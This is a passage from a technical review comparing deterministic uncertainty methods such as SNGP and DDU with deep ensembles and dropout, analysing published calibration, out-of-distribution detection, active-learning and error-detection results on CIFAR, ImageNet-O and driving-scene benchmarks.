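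*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. It added spectral normalisation to eight other methods and checked how well their epistemic uncertainty tracked a known target, roughly the extra error a model makes because it lacks data. In ensembles, the features preserved distances better, but the correlation with the target did not change. With dropout, it fell by 0.01. In the same study, a version of SNGP tracked the target much better than another Gaussian-process method without spectral normalisation (0.65 against 0.38), though the two also differ in their output layers. Spectral normalisation may therefore help a Gaussian process layer, which uses distances directly, but not an ensemble, which relies on disagreement among its members.

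### The amplitude and the temperature

The variance v(x) grows with the kernel amplitude, so a larger amplitude shrinks the logits more and makes every prediction less confident. The 2022 paper compares this to the temperature in temperature scaling. The team chose the amplitude by minimising NLL on a small set of held-out familiar images, which is how a temperature is normally fitted. The chosen values were 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100, 1 for ImageNet and 0.001 for genomics.

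SNGP's calibration was tuned on held-out data, but the paper reports no similar tuning for the ordinary network or the ensemble. This matters because temperature scaling alone more than halved an ordinary network's median ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 in the 2019 benchmark. The obvious control would be an ensemble with a single temperature fitted to its averaged prediction. Without it, SNGP's large lead on corrupted CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that distance awareness improves calibration more than disagreement among ensemble members does.

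Tuning probably doesn't explain all of SNGP's lead. Unlike a fixed temperature, SNGP's variance can rise as images get worse. The researchers also found that the amplitude generally had little effect on OOD detection, because multiplying all the variances by a constant leaves their order unchanged. SNGP's lead on house numbers is therefore harder to attribute to tuning than its lead in calibration.

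### Ensembles of SNGP models

One can combine SNGP with ensembling by training ten SNGP models and averaging them. On corrupted CIFAR-10, this lowers ECE to 0.042, less than half that of either method alone, and NLL to 0.590. It also gives the best near-OOD detection in the table on both datasets.

The 2022 paper explains this by arguing that the two methods contribute differently to uncertainty estimates. An ensemble can't average away a confident mistake that all its members share. It mostly adds uncertainty near the boundaries between classes, which its members place differently. SNGP changes how each network behaves far from the data, but it has only one set of features. Its covariance describes uncertainty about the last layer's weights given those features, and doesn't cover other features the network might have learned from another random start. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the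 same gap when they note that SNGP misses uncertainty between separate solutions. In an ensemble of SNGP models, every member's predictions become uncertain far from the data, and the members' predictions can also differ close to it.

In the same ablation on ensembles, ten networks with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation have an ECE of 0.041 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and a near-OOD AUROC of 0.920, both within 0.001 of the full SNGP ensemble. Ten networks with spectral normalisation and an ordinary last layer have an ECE of 0.090, close to the plain ensemble's 0.092.

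Combining SNGP with an ensemble does not always improve on a single SNGP model. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, the combination scores slightly lower. Its ECE on undamaged ImageNet photographs is 0.039, three times that of one SNGP model, and in genomics it is 0.049 compared with 0.019. Averaging changes how confident the predictions are, so an amplitude that suits one model may not suit ten. The paper lists separate amplitudes for the ensembles on the CIFAR sets (30 instead of 20, and 5 instead of 7.5), but only one each for ImageNet and genomics. That may be why calibration got worse on just those two, although the text experiment also had a single amplitude and its calibration did not get worse. Adding dropout to SNGP also hurt calibration on CIFAR-100, raising ECE on undamaged images from 0.030 to 0.128, although the paper states that both ways of combining models improve every measure.

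On CIFAR-10, training with AugMix, which uses random mixtures of altered copies of each image, had a larger effect than any of this and took less compute. One ordinary network trained with AugMix got 87.5% of the corrupted images right with an ECE of 0.035, both better than the ensemble of ten SNGP models. The researchers point out that the corrupted test images are similar to those AugMix produces, so the results are weak evidence of how well it handles kinds of damage that nobody anticipated. On CIFAR-100, AugMix raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images from 55.0% to 66.4% but left its ECE at 0.131. Adding SNGP lowered the ECE to 0.064.

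### Later work on images

In July 2026 Gillis and Trappenberg wrote that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection while using close to the computation of a single pass. The 2022 figures support this for calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, subject to the reservation about tuning, but not for near-OOD detection. Their summary also omits the ensemble's advantage in accuracy.

Recent applications of SNGP often leave ensembles out of their comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on images of white blood cells and of amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. SNGP separated familiar from OOD images better than an ordinary network did. The blood cell comparison also included dropout but no ensemble, so it doesn't show whether SNGP can replace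 an ensemble.

The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* includes SNGP, with the same bound of 6 and the same 1,024 random features, alongside ensembles of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network when ImageNet was the familiar data and the far-OOD sets were textures and photographs of wild species. In the far-OOD results above, ten ordinary networks did no better than one at spotting house numbers, but this is not a general property of ensembles. The benchmark scores inputs by epistemic uncertainty instead of by the highest class probability, which may account for part of the difference. The ensemble-based models took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, against 3 for a single model.

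## Feature density against small ensembles

SNGP replaces a network's last layer, whereas a simpler DUM keeps the ordinary classifier and checks afterwards how typical an image's features are of the training set. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues developed the best-known version, DDU, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). Their 2023 conference version, under the same title, adds a test on image segmentation and changes some of the figures. They concluded that DDU performs as well as deep ensembles in several settings. Their ensembles had three or five members, compared with ten in most of the SNGP experiments. Like the SNGP researchers, they were testing their own method, and one of them, Joost van Amersfoort, had earlier introduced DUQ.

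### How DDU works

DDU starts with a residual network trained in the usual way, with spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues made two small changes to keep the network sensitive to its input. When the network shrinks an image, DDU's shortcut connection averages all four pixels in each 2×2 patch, whereas a standard residual network's shortcut uses only the top-left one. DDU also uses a "leaky" ReLU, which preserves some information about negative values by multiplying them by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

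After training, one pass through the training set collects the features z of every image. For each class c, one computes the mean μ_c of its features, their covariance matrix Σ_c, and the share π_c of training images that belong to the class. The feature density of a new image is then

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the bell-shaped Gaussian density. This step needs no further training and no OOD examples. An earlier detector based on Mahalanobis distance used one covariance matrix for all classes. Mukhoti and colleagues found that separate matrices detected OOD images better in every case except house numbers. Separate matrices need more data, though. A class with fewer training images than features has a covariance matrix with no inverse, so one has to add a small constant to its diagonal before computing the density.

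DDU combines its two scores by checking the density first. If an image's density is lower than that of 99% of the training images, DDU flags the image as OOD and ignores the softmax. Otherwise, the softmax entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous. Most of the OOD results below use the density alone, so they don't test this combined rule.

### Why DDU keeps two scores

A mixture of Gaussians with one component per class also gives class probabilities, so one might hope to drop the softmax. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a single mixture can't in general do both jobs. Their argument starts from the identity

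log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z)

Good class probabilities require a high average log q(y|z), and a good density requires a high average log q(z). Fitting a Gaussian to each labelled class maximises the sum of these two averages, but may not maximise either one. If some mixture does maximise both, it is provably the one this fit produces.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, clustered around −5 and +5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that 4% of the labels are wrong at random. The correct probability for the majority label at −5 is 0.96. The class-by-class fit moves the means in to ±4.6 and widens the standard deviation to 2.2, because each labelled class contains a few points from the other cluster. At −5 it then gives a probability of about 0.9999, which no longer reflects the label noise. The fitted density is also too high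 at 0, where there is almost no data but the density is more than a fifth of its peak value.

No choice of standard deviation corrects both the density and the class probabilities with means of ±5. A standard deviation of 1 reproduces the density exactly but makes the class probabilities even more extreme. Getting 0.96 at −5 takes a standard deviation of about 4, which makes the clusters four times too wide. DDU avoids this conflict by taking class probabilities from the softmax. Its density still comes from the class-by-class fit, so heavy label noise could distort it.

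Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why softmax entropy can't replace the density. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy under an ensemble, the one with more mutual information, and so more epistemic uncertainty, must have the lower expected entropy. At least one member therefore has lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other, and nobody can tell in advance whether a given single network is such a member. The argument doesn't show how often this problem occurs, and softmax entropy does fairly well on ordinary benchmarks.

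Dirty-MNIST is a dataset designed to show how softmax entropy can confuse ambiguous inputs with OOD ones. Half of it is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and half is artificial images that blend two digits and have more than one plausible label. Three networks were trained on it and tested with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, as the OOD data. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three, because it was often as high for the ambiguous digits as for the clothes. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.714 with LeNet, an early convolutional network, 0.890 with VGG-16, a larger network without residual connections, and 0.999 with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. The networks differ in many ways besides the constraint on distances, but the comparison does show that how well feature density detects OOD data depends on the features it uses.

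### OOD detection on CIFAR

The main comparison uses the Wide ResNet-28-10, as the SNGP experiments did. Each ensemble has five members, and the results are averages over 25 runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Trained on | Model and OOD score | Accuracy (%) | ECE | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax baseline, entropy | 95.98 | 0.0085 | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
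| CIFAR-10 | DUQ | 94.60 | 0.0155 | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 96.04 | 0.0180 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDU, density | 95.97 | 0.0085 | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble (5), predictive entropy | 96.59 | 0.0076 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble (5), mutual information | 96.59 | 0.0076 | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax baseline, entropy | 80.26 | 0.0462 | 0.774 | – | 0.815 |
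| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.00 | 0.0433 | 0.857 | – | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-100 | DDU, density | 80.98 | 0.0410 | 0.875 | – | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble (5), predictive entropy | 82.79 | 0.0332 | 0.795 | – | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble (5), mutual information | 82.79 | 0.0332 | 0.770 | – | 0.828 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, DDU and the ensemble tie on house numbers, since the gap is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The ensemble is ahead on CIFAR-100 when it is scored by predictive entropy. On Tiny-ImageNet, DDU leads by 0.002 or 0.010, depending on which uncertainty score the ensemble uses. A user must choose one ensemble score in advance, so quoting the better one for each test slightly overstates the ensemble's performance.

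The preprint repeats these five tests with three other networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121, which makes twenty comparisons. DDU beats the better ensemble score in eighteen of them, but the gap is under 0.01 in seventeen of the twenty, so the results are better described as about equal. The ensemble's two wins both came with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the same near-OOD test on which ensembles beat SNGP in 2022. DDU's three leads of 0.01 or more all came from networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers.

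The largest of those leads is 0.875 against 0.795, and much of it seems to come from the network rather than the density. With plain softmax entropy, the same spectrally normalised network scores 0.854, which already beats the ensemble. The ensemble's members had no spectral normalisation. An ensemble of five normalised networks would have been a fairer opponent, and it might have closed most of the gap. (The SVHN figures also vary between studies: SNGP scores 0.940 here and 0.960 in its own team's tests.)

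Ablations of spectral normalisation give mixed results. Without it, DDU's density on CIFAR-10 networks has an AUROC of 0.961 on house numbers, 0.909 on CIFAR-100 and 0.906 on Tiny-ImageNet, all slightly lower than with it. Mukhoti and colleagues call the difference minimal and suggest that the residual connections account for most of the benefit. However, the difference is larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Tiny-ImageNet, where removing spectral normalisation lowers the density's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.781, below the softmax baseline.

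*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) repeated this kind of check with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation made little difference, both for an ordinary network and for the paper's own method, which ensembles only the last layer. This suggests that an existing residual network may not need spectral normalisation to support an added uncertainty score, but it doesn't settle the CIFAR-100 case.

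### What "on par with ensembles" covers

The claim of parity covers OOD detection and, as described below, choosing images to label, but not accuracy. The ensemble was more accurate with all four networks, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 to 2.9 on CIFAR-100. DDU can't be expected to match this, because its predictions come from one ordinary softmax.

The calibration results are less one-sided. Mukhoti and colleagues applied temperature scaling before measuring ECE, which removes one objection to the SNGP comparison. With the Wide ResNet, the ensemble had the lower ECE on both datasets. Across all four networks, each method had the lower ECE in four of the eight pairings of network and dataset, and DDU's was clearly lower with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (0.0100 against 0.0165). The density does not affect these figures, and DDU's 0.0085 on CIFAR-10 equals the softmax baseline's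 ECE.

These ECE figures are also for undamaged images only. The DDU experiments do include corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they use AUROC to measure how well each score separates them from clean ones. The SNGP papers instead tested whether a model's confidence stayed accurate as the images got worse. A score that reliably flags blurred photographs can still be a nuisance if the classifier labels most of them correctly.

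The 2023 version does test whether DDU's uncertainty picks out mistakes, in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. On Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs, DDU did better than a three-member ensemble on all three measures: how often confident predictions were right, how often wrong predictions were uncertain, and how often confidence and correctness agreed. A pass took 264 milliseconds with DDU and 876 with the ensemble. These results are evidence that feature density can indicate errors. In one example photograph, the density was low across a large patch that the network had misclassified, while softmax entropy was high only along the edges. But the ensemble was unusually weak here. Its segmentation score was 78.47, no better than the single network's 78.53, which suggests that its members had learned much the same thing.

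DDU has done worse in independent tests, including tests under gradual shift and on ImageNet. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that it also did badly on brain signals from people imagining movements. Averaged over the paper's datasets, DDU scored 0.089 below the deep ensemble and 0.066 below the plain softmax, and both differences were statistically significant.

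### ImageNet-O and the VGG-16 reversal

In a larger test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and used ImageNet-O as the OOD set. Each ensemble had three networks. The preprint and the conference paper give different AUROCs.

| Network | Version | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2021 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
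| ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.624 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 2021 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 2023 | 0.527 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| VGG-16 | 2021 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |
| VGG-16 | 2023 | 0.507 | 0.543 | 0.587 | 0.606 |

The accuracy and ECE figures are identical in the two versions, so the team presumably used the same networks and changed how it processed or scored the OOD images. For ResNet-50, DDU's score rose by 0.119 between versions. That is more than its lead over the ensemble in either version, so the size of the lead is not very reliable. The ranking is more reliable, because in both versions DDU beats the ensemble with the two residual networks and loses to it with VGG-16.

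The theory of feature collapse predicts this reversal, because VGG-16 lacks the residual connections that help to preserve differences between inputs. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. With VGG-16, the density scored 0.893 on house numbers and the ensemble scored 0.928. Adding spectral normalisation raised the density's score only to 0.896. Spectral normalisation alone does not stop a network from shrinking distances. However, collapse in VGG-16 is only partial, since its density still beat its softmax entropy on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 is also an older and less accurate design, so the lack of residual connections may not fully explain the reversal.

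Another possible explanation is how ImageNet-O was built. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) took images from ImageNet-22K, removed those belonging to the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of these classes with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear examples by hand. Because the set consists of images on which a ResNet-50's softmax fails, the softmax baseline's AUROC of about 0.5 follows almost by construction.

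The image selection did not handicap ResNet-50 in particular. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, lists softmax results for many networks, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives about 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and VGG-16, which had no role in choosing the images, scored 16.6%. Both are at chance level, so the selection doesn't explain why DDU and the ensemble swap ranks. Larger and newer networks did somewhat better, up to 24.8% for a vision transformer.

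Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out images that made a softmax uncertain, but not images with unusual features, which puts softmax-based scores at a disadvantage. A feature density can therefore still detect the remaining images, while each ensemble member's softmax is likely to be confident on them. Mutual information can recover some of the loss when confident members choose different classes, which may be why it beats predictive entropy with all three networks. DDU's lead on ImageNet-O is thus poor evidence that it would lead on OOD images chosen without favoring either method.

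ImageNet-O has a second defect. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 of its images and found that 20.2% of those they could judge contained an object from the 1,000 familiar classes. A detector that correctly treats those images as familiar can't score above about 0.90. On other contaminated test sets, removing such images helped a Mahalanobis score more than it helped softmax confidence, at least for the vision transformer they examined. Cleaning ImageNet-O might therefore widen DDU's lead.

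Scores on this test have since risen a great deal. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports a best AUROC on ImageNet-O of 0.958, from Maha++, which measures how far an image's features are from the training classes. A score that high means that Maha++ also ranks most of the contaminated images as unfamiliar, so not all of the increase is progress. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that the test is trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K, the source of its images. Still, DDU's basic idea of judging an image by its features has worked better on this dataset than DDU's own results suggest.

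### Choosing images to label

In *active learning*, a model selects images for people to label next. Epistemic uncertainty suits this task because labelling a merely ambiguous image teaches the model little. Mukhoti and colleagues began with 20 labelled MNIST digits. In each round, they added the five images with the highest uncertainty and retrained, until they had 300 labelled images. They compared one ResNet-18 with an ensemble of three.

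| Score used to choose images | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 185 |
| DDU, density | 160 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 155 |

DDU and the ensemble's mutual information are tied, differing by only one round of five images, but DDU needs one network per round instead of three. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 initial labels and 500 added per round, DDU was again competitive with the ensemble and better than softmax entropy.

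The differences were larger when the pool held 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information both clearly beat SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16. DDU's lead over the ensemble's predictive entropy, which wastes labels on images that have no single right answer, grew with the number of labels.

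This pool is extreme, with sixty ambiguous images for every clean one. Its construction also helps the ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues filtered the ambiguous images by the mutual information of an earlier ensemble to remove meaningless blends, so the pool may contain few ambiguous images that mutual information would pick by mistake. DDU had no such help, which makes its result here more impressive.

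The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* casts doubt on how much of this carries over to ordinary images. In its CIFAR-10 test, which also used a ResNet-18, ensembles clearly beat a single network that chose images by the gap between its two highest class probabilities. But ensembles that chose images at random matched that network too, so most of their advantage came from being better classifiers. Mukhoti and colleagues did not include random selection in their comparison. The benchmark names two single-network methods that came close to the ensembles. DUQ is one of them, but DDU is not. Scores that include aleatoric uncertainty did at least as well as purely epistemic ones. They did better on tabular data, possibly because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the borders between classes, where new labels are informative. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone, which is DDU's main attraction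 for active learning, brought no clear benefit in these tests.

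## An independent test under gradual shift

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of SNGP and DDU, and the DDU results provide little evidence on whether a low feature density goes with a wrong answer. In 2022 Postels and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich and Google, tested this directly. They built six DUMs in one software framework and compared them with deep ensembles, dropout and the softmax baseline on increasingly degraded images. None of the researchers had worked on SNGP or DDU, although three had helped to devise MIR, another of the six. Liu and colleagues had already measured SNGP's ECE on corrupted CIFAR images in 2020, so Postels and colleagues were not quite right to call their study the first to examine DUMs under distribution shift, but it covered far more DUMs.

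### The six methods

SNGP, DDU and DUQ aim for distance awareness, while the other three DUMs make the features informative in other ways. MIR adds a branch that reconstructs the image from the features, so the network can't discard everything irrelevant to the class. DCU starts with contrastive training, in which the network learns to match two altered copies of the same image and to tell them apart from other images. PostNet learns the feature density of each class during training, using normalising flows, which reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one.

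DDU, MIR, DCU and PostNet use feature density as their uncertainty score, and DUQ uses the distance to the nearest class centre. Of the deterministic methods, only SNGP bases its uncertainty on the model's predictions. Postels and colleagues used mutual information for the ensemble and dropout, and entropy for the softmax baseline.

The ensembles on CIFAR had ten members. The main text names ResNet-50 as the network for CIFAR, while the appendix describes a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The team chose each method's settings by its loss on validation data, without considering the quality of its uncertainty estimates. For DUQ on CIFAR-10, the best weight for the gradient penalty was zero, so DUQ ran without the constraint meant to make it distance-aware.

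### A measure of ranking

Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean error detection, so only the ranking of the predictions by confidence counts. A classifier that is 99% confident in every right answer and 98% confident in every wrong one would get a perfect score, even if half its answers were wrong. Their results therefore can't confirm or contradict the ECE results for SNGP.

They report AUROC and a measure of their own, the rAULC. To compute it, one sorts the N predictions from most to least certain and finds the accuracy F(k) on the first k of them, for every k from 1 to N. A random order would give about the overall accuracy F(N) each time. The area under the lift curve is the average improvement over that:

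AULC = (1/N) · [F(1)/F(N) + … + F(N)/F(N)] − 1

The rAULC divides the AULC by that of a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer before every wrong one. This corrects for an inaccurate classifier having more room to improve on its overall accuracy than an accurate one.

The four familiar inputs in the invented example from the first section show the arithmetic. Feature density ordered them A, D, B, C, and D was the only error. The accuracies over the first one, two, three and four inputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which gives an AULC of −0.028. A perfect order puts D last, which gives accuracies of 1, 1, 1 and 3/4 and an AULC of 0.25. The density's rAULC is therefore −0.028/0.25, or −0.11. The ensemble ordered the inputs perfectly, so its rAULC is 1.

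The two measures can rank methods differently. AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. In the rAULC, an error near the top of the list reduces the accuracy at every later step, so it lowers the score much more than an error near the bottom. The rAULC is therefore the better measure for users who plan to act only on the most certain predictions.

### Corrupted photographs

The first test used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, corrupted CIFAR test images like those in the SNGP experiments. For each of the 15 kinds of damage, the team pooled the clean images with the damaged ones at all five severity levels, computed both measures on the pool, and averaged the results over the kinds. Pooling favors scores that track how badly an image is damaged, even if they track nothing else, because most errors occur on badly damaged images. This should help feature density. The accuracies in the table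 are for clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-10-C rAULC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.882 | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.610 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.615 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.628 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.611 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
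| DDU | 0.884 | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.889 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.617 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.945 | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.642 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.882 | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.520 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | 0.860 | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |

The ensemble and dropout perform about equally well, and clearly better than the other methods. SNGP comes next. On CIFAR-10-C, its gain over the softmax baseline is three-quarters of the ensemble's when measured by AUROC but less than half when measured by rAULC, which suggests that too many of its errors are among its most certain answers.

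DDU does much worse than the softmax baseline on both datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, the other three density methods (MIR, DCU and PostNet) are slightly better than the baseline by AUROC and slightly worse by rAULC. On CIFAR-100-C they do worse than the baseline, except that PostNet has a marginally better rAULC.

DUQ has no results for CIFAR-100 because its training did not converge. DUQ uses a running average of each class's features as the class centre, and with 100 classes and only a few hundred images per class, these averages became too noisy.

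All of these networks are less accurate than those in the earlier comparisons. The softmax baseline here classified 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 61% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, while the Wide ResNets in the SNGP and DDU papers reached about 96% and 80%. The ranking might be different for more accurate classifiers.

### Street scenes and simulated driving

The second test measured error detection pixel by pixel in semantic segmentation. One dataset was Cityscapes-C, a corrupted version of a standard set of street photographs. The team made the other, CARLA-C, with a driving simulator. They trained the networks on midday scenes, then lowered the sun in small steps until it was 5 degrees below the horizon, or increased the rain in four steps. The route and the objects stayed the same, so only light and weather changed.

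Three of the DUMs were excluded because DUQ again failed to converge, DCU's contrastive training was too computationally demanding, and PostNet's training was unstable. The table reports mIoU, the usual accuracy score for segmentation, on undamaged images. It is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

| Method | Cityscapes mIoU | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA mIoU | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
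|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

On CARLA-C, the simulated driving data, SNGP is marginally behind the softmax baseline, by 0.001 in AUROC and 0.005 in rAULC, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats it. The ensemble has the best AUROC and the softmax baseline the best rAULC, so their statement that ensembles are best on CARLA-C holds only for AUROC. The table gives no variation between runs, and the paper is inconsistent about whether there were three runs or five, so it seems fairest to treat all three methods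 as tied on CARLA-C. On Cityscapes-C, SNGP and the ensemble also tie, and both are somewhat better than the softmax baseline. The large advantage that ensembles had on CIFAR is therefore mostly absent on these two datasets.

An average over all conditions can hide serious failures. In the paper's sample images with the sun below the horizon, all four models shown (softmax, dropout, SNGP and MIR) labelled the whole sky as a building, and the softmax network was the most confident.

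DDU's AUROC of 0.467 on CARLA-C is slightly worse than chance. The paper doesn't explain why, but a change in light could easily cause it. A road at dusk looks unlike any road in the training data, so its density is low, but the network may still label it correctly. A dark, uniform sky may have much the same features as a wall, so its density is high even though the label is wrong.

### The same methods on unfamiliar images

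The appendix reports OOD detection for most of the same methods. These are the AUROCs in the proceedings version. STL10 is another set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs STL10 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs STL10 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.735 |
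| Deep ensemble | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| DUQ | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.766 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.726 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.744 | 0.795 | 0.686 |
| MIR | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| DDU | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| DCU | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.978 | 0.755 |

At least one DUM beats the ensemble on four of the six pairs. DCU does best overall, with by far the highest scores on house numbers, but its contrastive training also gave it the most accurate classifier. SNGP, MIR and DDU each beat the ensemble on two pairs, although DDU's lead on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is smaller than its variation between runs. MIR and DCU are fairly good at OOD detection but mediocre at error detection, which supports the paper's main point that success at one does not guarantee the other.

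The ensemble's clearest win is on STL10, but this test is questionable. Nine of STL10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes, so for a network trained on CIFAR-10, most of these images show familiar objects photographed differently. A score that separates them well has detected a distribution shift, but it is debatable whether it should treat a photograph of a cat as unfamiliar.

The near-OOD results also differ sharply from earlier ones. Using mutual information, the ensemble scores 0.758 here on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while five-member ensembles scored 0.913 on the same pair in the DDU experiments.

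The gap is even larger for DDU. Its inventors reported 0.979 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but Postels and colleagues got 0.663. Weaker classifiers probably explain some of the difference. However, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), which introduced a DUM called LDU, reports 0.820 for DDU on a network with 88% accuracy. That is still well above 0.663, so the reimplementation by Postels and colleagues may also have lowered their result. They used public code for DUQ and SNGP but list none for DDU. Their appendix also says they trained DDU's Gaussians for 100 epochs on 64 batches. At 128 images per batch, that would be about 8,000 of the 50,000 training images, whereas DDU's inventors compute the means and covariances directly from all of them.

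A density that barely separates images of house numbers from images of lorries is unlikely to do well at other tasks, including error detection. The CIFAR results are therefore weak evidence about DDU as originally implemented.

### Two explanations for the poor ranking

Postels and colleagues give two reasons for the weakness of density scores. The first, already mentioned, is that features carry information unrelated to correctness. The second, given in the main text, is that a density ignores the predicted probabilities.

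A small calculation shows how much harm the irrelevant information can do. Suppose that there are 100 features, and that two classes form round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 6 apart. An image halfway between the centres is equally likely to belong to either class. Its log density is 4.5 lower because it is 3 away from each centre along the line between them. But ordinary variation in the other 99 features gives the log density a standard deviation of about 7, so the density would rank this ambiguous image as more uncertain than a typical one only about 65% of the time. The class probabilities depend on the difference between the squared distances to the two centres, in which the other 99 features cancel out, so they give the ambiguous image exactly 0.5 and a typical image nearly 1.

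The appendix offers a different argument, about the network's weights. Let z be the features, x the input and θ the weights, with q(θ) describing how plausible different weights are given the training data. The full distribution of the features is then

p(z | data) = ∫ [ ∫ p(z | x, θ) p(x | data) dx ] q(θ) dθ

A DUM has one fixed set of weights, so it computes only the inner integral, over inputs. It underestimates the uncertainty because it leaves out the variation across networks that fit the data equally well.

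Fixed weights could explain why the softmax baseline does worse than the ensemble, but not why DDU does worse than the softmax baseline, since both have fixed weights. Dropout's results on CIFAR support this explanation of the ensemble's advantage, because dropout varies the weights within one network and does about as well as ten networks. SNGP also fits, because it allows for uncertainty about the last layer's weights but not about the features, and its scores fall in between. The driving results on CARLA-C fit less well, because the ensemble's AUROC is only 0.009 higher than the softmax baseline's and dropout does worse than the baseline.

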